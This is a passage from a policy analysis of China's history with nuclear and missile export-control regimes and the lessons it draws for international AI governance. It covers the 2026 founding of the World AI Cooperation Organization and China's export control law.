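India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China was the most prominent of several members that would not agree to admit India. It argued that new members should belong to the NPT. China said that if the group wanted to admit countries outside the treaty, it should first agree on criteria that applied to all of them and then consider individual applicants.

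China still holds to the principle. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, describes strengthening the NPT as the "goal of and criterion for" the group's work. This position is reasonable, since the group's main task is to carry out a duty under that treaty. But France took part in the group from the start and did not join the NPT until 1992, so treaty membership has not always been a requirement. China also sells reactors to Pakistan, which is outside the treaty.

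China's position has an obvious strategic use in protecting Pakistan's chance of membership. India can already buy reactors and fuel under the 2008 exemption, so membership would mainly give it a say in the group's decisions. Since those require consensus, India could then keep Pakistan out permanently. A common rule for both countries would prevent this. An AI club that admitted new members by consensus would likewise let each founder block the others' partners.

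### The missile promises of 1992 and 1994

China's promises about missiles began with a dispute over American sanctions. In June 1991 the United States penalised two Chinese companies for deals in missile technology. When Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November, Chinese officials told him they would observe the MTCR only if Washington lifted its bans on selling computers and satellite parts to China, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that they were then reluctant to put the promise in writing, and that 17 American senators complained of continuing sales.

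On 1 February 1992 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen confirmed in a letter that China would abide by the regime's "guidelines and parameters", according to the US State Department's *China's Adherence to Missile Control Guidelines* (1992). The United States lifted the sanctions on 23 March.

The scope of this promise was unclear. The MTCR has guidelines, which tell governments how to decide on exports, and an annex, which lists the controlled items. In 1996 the State Department said that China had committed itself to both. But according to a Senate committee report from 2000, the department had told Congress that China had accepted the guidelines but not the annex. On that interpretation, the promise covered complete missiles above the threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, but did not clearly cover the parts and materials for making them.

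China's promises referred to the original 1987 guidelines, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. In January 1993 the members added a strong presumption against exporting any missile they judged to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction, even one below the threshold (Ozga 1994). China never made clear whether it accepted this addition.

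In August 1993 the United States imposed new sanctions because Chinese companies had sold Pakistan parts for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. China said the M-11 was outside the regime because it flew less than 300 km with its standard warhead of about 800 kg. American officials replied that the missile would fly farther with a lighter warhead.

A joint statement on 4 October 1994 settled the argument in Washington's favour. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching 300 km with 500 kg, so a missile that fell short of that range only because it carried a heavier warhead was still covered. The United States agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal 1994) comments that "history repeated itself" in this exchange.

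The two sides described the new promise differently. Secretary of State Warren Christopher said it established a "global and verifiable" ban on missiles and their components (Scherr, 1994, *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*). China's later summary, *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (State Council Information Office, 2003), limits the promise to the missiles themselves. Neither version covered missiles launched from aircraft or ships, and the Chinese version also left China free to help a buyer develop its own missile.

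This kind of help came to worry American officials most. The CIA reported that Chinese entities increased their assistance to Pakistan's ballistic missile programme in the first half of 1999. The complete M-11s were an older problem, and the Clinton administration took eight years to determine, in 2000, that Pakistan had received them. A State Department spokesman attributed the delay to the high standard of evidence the sanctions law required and to the serious diplomatic and economic consequences of sanctions.

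### From the 2000 pledge to the rejected application

By then the two governments were working on another deal. On 21 November 2000 China declared that it did not intend to help any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It used the MTCR's range and payload to define these missiles. It promised to publish a list of missile-related items, including dual-use ones, and to require a licence for exporting them. It also promised to take special care when exporting unlisted items to countries developing such missiles. The full text is in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000).

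This pledge closed the gap left by the 1994 statement, because it covered development as well as finished missiles. But it still left out cruise missiles and shorter-range missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons. China said it would publish the list "at an early date" but set no deadline. It also avoided naming the MTCR. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that an embassy spokesman, asked why China did not join, said there was no "rush" and pointed out that others had drawn up the regime without China.

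In return, Washington waived sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing licences for American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. The Washington Times then reported that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in early 2001. On 1 September the State Department imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for transfers to Pakistan, which again blocked satellite exports to China. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), China insisted that the promise did not apply to contracts it had signed earlier. China later made almost the same argument about Chashma, but the suppliers' group had an agreed exemption for old contracts, which the missile pledge lacked.

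China published the regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, two months before President Jiang Zemin met President Bush. Exporters needed a licence for missiles, for items used directly in them and for related dual-use goods. Buyers had to promise not to use the goods for any purpose other than the one stated or pass them on without Chinese consent. China described its list as "generally the same" as the MTCR annex, which was most of what the Americans had been asking for since 1992. But it did not promise to treat each export as a member would. According to the 2003 white paper, officials decide on licences case by case, whereas MTCR members apply a strong presumption of refusal to the most capable missiles.

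China held talks with the MTCR's members in Paris and Beijing in early 2004 and formally applied to join that September, according to a white paper carried by China Daily (2005). The members admit new countries only by consensus, and they have never agreed to admit China. American doubts about Chinese enforcement are a likely reason. In November 2004 the CIA director told Congress that in the second half of 2003 Chinese entities had helped Pakistan move towards mass-producing solid-fuel missiles.

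### Matching the lists without joining

China has never joined the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it held two rounds of talks with each in 2004 and 2005. It has followed the Australia Group's list closely. In October 2002 it issued rules on dual-use biological agents and on chemical weapons precursors and equipment, and in its 2003 white paper it claimed that its lists covered virtually everything on the group's list. The white paper also describes a catch-all control that applies if an exporter knows "or should know" of a proliferation risk. As written, this is stricter than the Australia Group's version, which requires actual knowledge or a government warning.

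China made a weaker claim about Wassenaar, saying only that it had drawn on the experience of "the relevant multilateral mechanism" when it wrote its first list of military exports in 2002. The white paper does not claim to match Wassenaar's dual-use entries for electronics and computers, the area closest to AI, so China's copying of the regimes' lists was least complete there.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, put controls on nuclear, biological, chemical, missile and other sensitive goods under one statute. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 replaced several older sets of dual-use rules, including the missile rules of 2002, and introduced a single dual-use list. That should make it easier for an exporter or customs officer to see what needs a licence. The law allows the government to protect China's own security and interests as well as to prevent proliferation,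 and China has used it to control minerals and technology.

The 2025 white paper is much less favorable to the regimes than earlier white papers were. NTI noted that the 2003 paper dropped China's old criticism of the regimes and treated them as models. The 2025 paper mentions only "contacts" with the three regimes China does not belong to, and urges them to keep to technical matters and not interfere with peaceful uses or normal trade.

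In October 2021 China took this complaint to the UN General Assembly. Together with other countries, it introduced a resolution that affirms every state's right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. The resolution also calls for removing "undue restrictions" on developing countries. The Assembly adopted it, though most Western governments voted against it, and adopted it again at its sessions beginning in 2022 and 2024. China's white paper says the later votes passed by an overwhelming majority but doesn't give the figures.

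The General Assembly resolution is not binding, so no supplier has to change its licensing. It gives buyers a text to cite when they complain about a refusal, but it does not define which restrictions are undue. Almost any government could oppose undue restrictions in principle, but governments disagree about cases such as advanced chips, which both universities and armies can use.

### The evidence on compliance since 2018

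US government reports indicate that the Chinese government no longer transfers complete missile systems or takes direct part in spreading nuclear technology. US officials now object to the conduct of Chinese companies and traders. According to State Department reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, these suppliers provided items on the MTCR's list to missile programmes in Pakistan, Iran, Syria and North Korea in 2018. The United States raised several missile cases with China in 2022, and most remained unresolved when the State Department published its 2023 report.

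The 2024 and 2025 editions do not discuss Chinese missile transfers, but a separate State Department report covered similar sales in both years, so the omission does not show an improvement. In April 2026 the department stated that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme.

The sanctions show more clearly what these goods are. In September 2024 the United States penalised a Chinese entity for helping Pakistan obtain equipment to test large rocket motors. In April 2025 it sanctioned five entities over ingredients for Iranian missile fuel. It added another company to its export blacklist in March 2025 for contributing to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities. If that accusation is right, the company did what China promised in 1996 not to do, though the notice does not show that the Chinese government knew.

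The government's responsibility is the hardest part to judge. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted enough effort to stopping the trade, and that after twenty years this "becomes a choice". The case of Karl Lee, a trader whom American officials accused of repeated transfers to Iran, lends his view some support. In 2014 a congressional committee was still asking for a report on China's support for Lee. But even a government that tries would find it difficult to spot a few shipments of metal or chemicals among China's enormous exports, and smugglers have also moved large numbers of chips past American export controls.

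The evidence China offers is mainly about its laws. In 2003 it reported punishing the companies and individuals behind an unspecified number of illegal exports. The non-proliferation chapter of the 2025 paper describes training for companies, cooperation between agencies and prompt investigation of violations, but no individual case. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often China refuses a licence or prosecutes an exporter. They cannot fully check the American accusations either, because much of the evidence comes from intelligence, and Washington has sometimes timed sanctions decisions to suit its diplomacy. Both accounts can be largely true, because China has a fairly complete set of rules but enforces them unevenly.

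### Why China's policy changed

Evan Medeiros, an American specialist on China who later advised President Obama, argues in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American diplomacy had a significant and lasting influence on China's nonproliferation policy. He argues that, over time, it also helped Chinese officials recognise the dangers of proliferation. His account covers 1980 to 2004, so it ends when China's interest in the regimes was at its height.

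If Chinese officials did learn to see proliferation as a danger, they had good reason. When India openly became a nuclear power by testing weapons in May 1998, it cited China's nuclear ties to Pakistan as a justification. If the same explanation holds for AI, China would accept limits on a capability once its own experts believed that capability threatened China, and would keep to them without further inducements. Joint testing and shared accident reports would then be worthwhile even before there was an agreement.

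The timing of the promises points to something more like a purchase.

| Year | What the United States gave | What China promised | What American officials reported later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Lifted the 1991 sanctions | To follow the MTCR's guidelines and parameters | Sales of M-11 parts to Pakistan |
| 1994 | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | No exports of ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold | More help for Pakistan's missile programme in 1999 |
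| 1997 | Agreed to put a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect | No new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Concerns by 2002 about possible renewed contacts |
| 2000 | Waived sanctions; resumed satellite licences | No help with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; a published control list | Sales of missile components to Pakistan in 2001 |

If other countries have to offer China benefits to get it to comply, an AI club should expect that compliance to last only as long as the benefits do. Sales of advanced chips could be the incentive, as satellite launches were in 2000, provided the United States held some sales back until China had agreed to a rule. The club would also have to write that rule carefully, because China mostly kept to the narrow wording of its 1994 promise while its companies did something the wording did not clearly forbid.

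But inducements do not fully explain China's conduct. The sanctions of September 2001 ended the satellite benefit after less than a year, and China still published its missile regulations in 2002. It may have hoped to win the licences back or to improve the atmosphere for the summit with Bush. Neither motive would explain why the government has, according to the United States, stayed out of direct transfers for so long since.

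China may have limited its exports partly because it came to have less to lose by doing so. It began selling nuclear material because it needed foreign currency. Twenty years later it was becoming one of the world's largest exporters of ordinary goods, and the income from a few missiles was hardly worth a quarrel with its best customers. China would give up more by accepting limits on AI, which it regards as important to its whole economy and its armed forces. Its missile record therefore probably makes it look more willing to accept such limits than it would be.

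Neither learning nor purchase explains China's dealings with Pakistan very well. China supplied the M-11s and the disputed reactors, and Chinese companies have continued to supply Pakistan's missile programme. China has a strong interest in keeping Pakistan able to balance India. It was less protective of Iran. It gave up nuclear cooperation there in 1997 and voted for UN sanctions several times between 2006 and 2010, although it kept investing in Iranian oil and gas. The present trade with Iran looks more like profit-seeking by companies and weak enforcement than support for an ally, though it is hard to tell the difference from outside.

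If China took this selective approach to an AI agreement, it could sincerely support a ban on giving dangerous models to terrorists and still supply chips or powerful models to a friendly government that the other members distrusted. The United States might well do the same, as it did for India. Members would do better to negotiate the exceptions openly at the start than to discover them through a dispute like the one over Chashma.

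Medeiros's combination of pressure and learning seems to best explain the Chinese state's own conduct up to 2004, but it explains less of what traders did. Frontier AI may be easier for China's government to control, because the country has only a few leading laboratories, all well known to the government, while thousands of companies can ship metal or chemicals. The government loses that advantage once a laboratory publishes a model's weights.

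### Whether exclusion made compliance worse

China's diplomats have long argued that countries should have a part in writing the rules they follow. Chemical weapons control offers some evidence for this. China helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to all parties, and by October 2003 it had received 68 inspections under the treaty, which were more intrusive than anything a supplier regime has ever asked of it.

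The comparison between nuclear goods and missiles gives less support to the argument that membership matters. China accepted the nuclear suppliers' main safeguards rule as a member, then built reactors that other members thought the rule forbade. It adopted most of the missile list as an outsider, and its government stopped exporting complete missiles. The comparison is imperfect, since China's nuclear exports may already have been under better control when the suppliers admitted it, and reactors are much harder to sell discreetly than missile parts.

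China's record did not clearly change after the MTCR failed to admit it. American officials reported similar sales to Pakistan and Iran before and after the 2004 application. The failure probably removed one reason for China to improve. In 2000 the State Department had said that China's new commitments, if it carried them out fully, would be major steps towards membership. China published the regulations but was not admitted, though American officials would answer that it never fully carried out its commitments.

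Exclusion also causes practical problems. China does not see the refusals that MTCR members report to one another, so a Chinese licensing officer may unknowingly approve an order from a buyer that several other governments have already refused. And because China's obligations were in letters and joint statements, the American and Chinese governments spent years disagreeing about whether China had accepted the MTCR annex. In the dispute over Chashma, by contrast, American officials could at least point to a written rule that China had agreed to. An AI club that left China out could reduce both problems by giving it the full text of the rules to adopt and telling it about refused buyers who might try a Chinese supplier next.

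## China's case against exclusive blocs, and the organisation it founded

Chinese diplomats complained for years that other countries had written the missile rules without China. On AI, they have widened the complaint into an argument against "small circles", a Chinese expression for groups of countries that cooperate among themselves and shut others out. Since July 2026, China has also been able to offer WAICO as an alternative.

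### Four objections to a club

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. One principle in this short statement is that countries should not form exclusive groups to keep others from developing AI. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text of a longer July 2025 document, which adds practical tasks such as building data centres and agreeing on standards. A government white paper on global governance followed in June 2026, and Xi returned to the subject in a speech in Shanghai that July. These documents and speeches contain four objections to exclusive groups, and a club could address some without addressing the rest.

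The first is that every state should have an equal say. Under the 2023 initiative, all countries would have the same right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and developing countries would have a greater voice in governing it.

The second concerns development. The Action Plan calls AI "an international public good". The phrase fits published model weights, which anyone can copy without depriving anyone else, much better than it fits chips or electricity. When the white paper came out, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as China's response to calls from the Global South, a loose term for developing countries, to close the gap in digital technology and AI. In his speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding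 nations* (2026).

The third objection is to technology barriers. The initiative opposes monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It does not name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious example, and China has more at stake in this objection than in the others.

The fourth objection is that the United Nations should be at the centre. In 2023 China supported talks within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI, and the Action Plan calls the UN the main channel for this work. Since each country has one vote in the General Assembly, this objection partly supports the first.

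| Objection | An allied club | A club of all holders |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say | China and most other countries have no vote | China has a vote, but most countries still have none |
| Right to development | Depends on what outsiders can still buy | Depends on what outsiders can still buy |
| No technology barriers | Fails if members deny chips to China | Could satisfy China if members stop restricting one another |
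| Central role for the UN | Fails unless the club answers to a UN body | Fails unless the club answers to a UN body |

Admitting China to a club would therefore serve China's interests better than its principles, because China would gain a vote and perhaps more chips, but countries such as Ethiopia and Laos would still be excluded.

China's texts also address safety. The 2023 initiative calls for AI to stay under human control and proposes testing systems according to their risk, and the Action Plan calls on countries to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. But neither explains what should happen when one country's right to develop AI endangers another. Few people would dispute a right to build a system that reads hospital scans, but a right to train a model that could help someone design a virus is more contentious. Recognising a universal right to develop AI doesn't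 settle where governments should draw the line.

### Whether the argument holds

The argument addresses a real problem. The American chip quotas of January 2025 and the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 both affected countries that had no say in them, which gave even governments friendly to Washington reason to want a vote.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the same theme at the Shanghai conference where Xi announced WAICO. AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", he said, and every nation needs a seat at the table, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Chinese press coverage emphasised his presence, and he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. But a deal between Washington and Beijing would not meet his standard of a seat for every nation, and neither would WAICO as long as most of the UN's 193 members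 are outside it.

Equal votes also suit some decisions better than others. If all UN members voted on whether to halt the largest training runs, nearly all of them would give up nothing by voting yes, because they have no such runs, and the two or three that do could ignore the result. A vote of all states makes more sense when every country has something to lose, such as when deciding who should have access to defensive tools or who should pay for the damage from an accident.

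People who doubt China's sincerity usually point to its own memberships. It has a veto in the UN Security Council, and it has used the consensus rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to help keep India out. It also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that chooses its own members and had ten after Belarus joined in 2024. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which the SCO's leaders agree to coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to use the group's banking consortium to support investment. Chinese diplomats might well call the same agreement among Western governments a "small circle".

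On the evening of WAICO's signing ceremony, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that China had set up the organisation with "like-minded countries", an expression American officials also use for their own coalitions. 吳 reports the remark in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* for the Hong Kong news site HK01.

A Chinese official could reply that the initiative objects only to groups that obstruct other countries, and that the SCO doesn't stop anyone from buying chips. This is a fair answer for the SCO, but it doesn't work for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exists to withhold technology. China could better defend that group with the argument it uses against India's membership, that the suppliers carry out a duty under the NPT, a nearly universal treaty.

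China could coherently argue that a few states may restrict a technology only once nearly all states have agreed on the purpose of the restriction. This principle would rule out a supplier regime for AI today, because no treaty defines that purpose. A club's founders could work towards meeting it by first seeking a short universal agreement against, say, helping terrorists make biological weapons, with the suppliers' detailed rules to follow. China's case is weaker, however, because it built the disputed reactors in Pakistan despite this principle.

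China has also attended small meetings when invited. Two weeks after Xi announced the initiative, a Chinese vice minister attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. The Chinese delegate repeated at the summit that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, which does not seem to have kept anyone from signing.

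Some Chinese scholars have long favoured talks among the leading AI powers. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who moved to Tsinghua University, wrote with the retired American general John Allen in 2020 that their countries should work together to limit AI in weapons. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and several Chinese colleagues met Western scientists in Beijing and proposed red lines for developers everywhere, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These scholars spoke for themselves, but Fu's career suggests that Chinese officials consider the idea at least respectable.

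Their approach starts from who could cause an accident, while the official argument starts from who would suffer from one. The two are compatible if the leading powers negotiate first and others then have a real chance to change the result. The Chinese government appears to be keeping both options open. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, drawing on Reuters reporting, says Beijing was also preparing for AI talks with Washington when WAICO's founders signed their agreement.

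### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters. Xi put the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at their summit in South Korea on 1 November. He hoped the organisation would supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai.

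For almost a year, no other country publicly announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, on the eve of the next World AI Conference, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), which means many of those represented had not signed.

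Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July, and representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government put the number of founding members at 38.

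The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the figure of 38 and said that China was the first country to ratify, according to another Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). So none of the other founders had ratified in the first sixteen weeks after the signing. The spokesman also described getting the organisation up and running as work still to be done.

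WAICO went from a proposal to a signed treaty in less than twelve months, which is a counterexample to the argument, often made by supporters of small groups, that treaties open to everyone are too slow for AI. But much of the delay in other treaties came from bargaining over what each party had to give up. The IAEA's founders, for example, had to settle what inspectors could do inside other countries' reactors. If WAICO's members have taken on few such burdens, they had much less to negotiate.

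### What the founders agreed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three main functions for the organisation: harmonising technical standards, making systems from different suppliers work together, and supporting open-source AI. It also includes wider access to AI and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" products among the organisation's objectives.

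Neither account mentions any duty to test frontier models, report accidents, admit inspectors or restrict exports. The founders probably promised to cooperate on safety in general terms and left any rules for later. The summaries could have left out an important article of the agreement, but a binding limit on frontier models would have been its most newsworthy part, and the Chinese government had good reason to publicise it.

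The ministry's account also omits the organisation's governing bodies, its budget, how members vote and how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. The voting rules are the most interesting omission, because they will show whether China applies its first principle to an organisation of its own. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade earlier, China has just over a quarter of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need three-quarters. A bank has a reason to give its largest shareholder more votes, but WAICO has no shareholders. If each member has one vote, 37 countries could in principle adopt a standard that the Chinese government dislikes. Weighted votes or a consensus rule would protect China from this, but a consensus rule would cause the same paralysis as in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

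Money could matter as much as votes. If China pays most of the budget, the staff will have to consider what China wants, even if each country has one vote. Shared funding would reduce this pressure, but many members are poor, and some joined hoping to receive help rather than pay for it.

Joining seems easy. The eight countries that signed in late July apparently count as founders alongside the original 29, and the foreign ministry has invited more to join. No published account describes an entrance test. Sudan, where a civil war began in 2023, was able to sign through its ambassador in Beijing. In the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, by contrast, a government would first have to show that it could regulate its own AI industry. An organisation for training officials can be this open, since the countries that most need training would fail such a test. Such openness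 would be a problem for an organisation that shared advanced chips or details of unfixed software flaws.

### The relation to the United Nations

WAICO is outside the UN system. According to a summary in China Economic Review, the Chinese business magazine Caixin called it a push to shape technology governance from outside the UN. This is somewhat at odds with China's position in 2023, when it wanted countries to discuss a new institution inside the UN framework, and in 2025, when it called the UN the main channel.

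A month after Li Qiang made his proposal, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both open to countries of every political persuasion. TNW reported that at the dialogue's meeting in July 2026, a week before the signing in Shanghai, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a way to reduce inequality. Given such disagreement, a UN body might have taken years to agree on a work programme. China could get an organisation much sooner by starting with the countries that wanted one, which is the same argument Western writers make for their own small clubs.

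Guterres's attendance gave WAICO a kind of blessing, but it doesn't settle how WAICO and the UN will work together. Golestan Sally Radwan, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, said in Shanghai that she hoped the UN would be invited to take part and that so far the organisation was "mainly between countries". This was probably a sincere wish rather than a criticism, since it appears in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), a collection of friendly comments from the conference. Still, it suggests that UN agencies did not yet have a definite role.

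Guterres may have wanted more from the organisation than its founders had promised. According to a machine-generated summary of a Caixin Global report, he praised China's open models and asked for standards on model testing, risk identification and liability that countries would recognise across borders. If the summary is accurate, he was describing work that a frontier AI club would need someone to do.

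### Who joined and what they control

The table groups the known members by region. The July figures come from TNW, and their total of 29 counts China separately from the 12 other Asian countries TNW lists.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Qatar and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
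| Africa | 10, including Cameroon, Egypt and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The members named in the table have roughly 3 billion people, more than a third of the world's total, but the organisation has a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72%, which leaves at most 28% for the organisation. Much of that remainder is in Europe, Japan and other places that have not joined, so the organisation's real share is probably not far above China's own tenth.

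China is also the only member with laboratories close to the frontier. No EU country has joined, nor have the United States, Britain or Canada, and published reports do not list Japan, South Korea or India among the Asian signatories. WAICO therefore lacks the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and apparently South Korea, which makes memory chips. Even if all 38 members obeyed a rule, it would not affect most frontier development. The rule could still be worthwhile if it covered China's laboratories, but China could adopt it on its own.

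Western Europe is absent from WAICO, although Britain, France and Germany were among the 57 founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. They joined the bank even though Washington had urged its allies to stay away, because they hoped for influence and for contracts to build roads and power stations. WAICO has so far offered rich countries no comparable reward, and Europeans who want to shape AI rules can do so through the EU's own law.

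WAICO's members do have room to grow. Kazakhstan is planning a "Data Center Valley" with a capacity of up to one gigawatt, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a gigawatt could run roughly 700,000 of them, about forty times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 1e26 FLOP. The plan may shrink or stall, as such plans often do, but it shows how a country with no frontier laboratory could become an important host for a foreign one.

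Kazakhstan also shows that members have not chosen one side. It was the first Central Asian country to join the American-led Pax Silica declaration, and it also signed the WAICO agreement (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, 2026). That is sensible for a country that wants American chips, Chinese models and investment from both countries. Indonesia and Brazil, two other founders, are among the five countries that now need American licences for advanced chips. This gives them equally good reasons to cultivate another supplier and to stay on good terms with the United States.

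This mixture would make it hard for the organisation to share hardware. Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba all face severe American export restrictions. If WAICO built a computing centre for its members with Nvidia chips, it would have to keep those four out or risk losing its supply. It could use Chinese chips instead, but Huawei's output is still small and Chinese companies want most of it. Open-weight models are much easier to share, which may partly explain why they feature so heavily in what China offers.

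### Development body, standards venue or counterweight

Analysts quoted by TNW describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7. In November the foreign ministry promised a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, which supports this description. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia with such training and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

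The numbers are modest so far. Xi's 5,000 training places over five years come to 1,000 a year. If they all went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year, which is enough for a ministry's AI department but not for an industry. Caixin Global also lists cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. A small government may value early warning of a cyclone far more than a vote on frontier models. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee at the UN's intellectual property agency, pointed out to CGTN that one advantage of definite numbers is that outsiders can check them.

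The case for seeing WAICO as a venue for standards rests on the functions that the post-Soviet communications body lists and on Xi's November 2025 proposal. Standards can bring commercial advantages. If members' ministries require AI systems to connect to public databases in a way that Chinese products already do, other suppliers have to redesign theirs or lose the contract. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said that countries now compete for the chance to help shape international rules, among other things. Kazakhstan has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office.

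Standards could also be WAICO's largest contribution to safety. China is outside the network of testing institutes, but a test that WAICO published would reach Chinese laboratories and dozens of countries that buy their models. The test would help a wider agreement only if it resembled the network's tests closely enough for officials to compare the results. If the two systems were incompatible, each side would have a reason to dismiss the other's findings.

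PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from an American business news site, takes the third view, that Beijing is building its influence over the rules into an institution. The membership partly supports this. Nine of the SCO's ten members (all but India) have signed, as have several governments with very bad relations with Washington. The 38 countries could also vote together at the UN, where China has already won majorities for its resolution on access to peaceful technology.

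But a bloc needs members who will follow its leader, and Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam would be unlikely to follow China on anything that required sacrifice. Vietnam has disputes with China in the South China Sea. Such countries can take the training, attend the meetings and still buy American cloud services. If China tried to turn WAICO into an alliance, WAICO would probably lose some of the members that make it look representative.

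The development view has the best evidence at present, because China has promised training and access. Standards are a plausible next step, and China would benefit diplomatically from either. None of this gives the United States much reason to join or object. That could change if the organisation placed requirements on Chinese developers, such as letting experts from other member countries test a model before its weights are published. China would then be accepting a limit on its own laboratories that it has never accepted in any international body, and the United States would find it harder to dismiss WAICO as a forum that produces only talk.

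## China's export controls as a supplier's leverage of its own

China can put pressure on an allied club without WAICO. It refines most of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, motors and chipmaking materials. It also dominates the supply of several other minerals that chipmakers use. Since 2020 it has built an export licensing system that resembles the American one. The government uses this system for non-proliferation, but has increasingly used it to respond to American controls and tariffs.

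### How the Chinese system works

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires exporters to get a licence for anything on the government's control list. It also lets the government control unlisted goods for up to two years at a time, and ban sales to a particular country, company or person. The law's catch-all control on unlisted items is unusually broad. Supplier regimes tie theirs to weapons and certain military uses, but a Chinese exporter also needs a licence if it knows or should know that an unlisted item may endanger China's "national security or interest".

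Another clause allows China to take "reciprocal measures" against a country that abuses export controls to harm it, as the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported when the law passed. The International Bar Association's *Export controls and economic sanctions policy in China* describes it as a deterrent. The law therefore allowed retaliation almost two years before the United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022.

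China's dual-use regulations of December 2024 set out the detailed procedure. China published the accompanying single control list two weeks earlier, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *China's dual-use export control regulations*.

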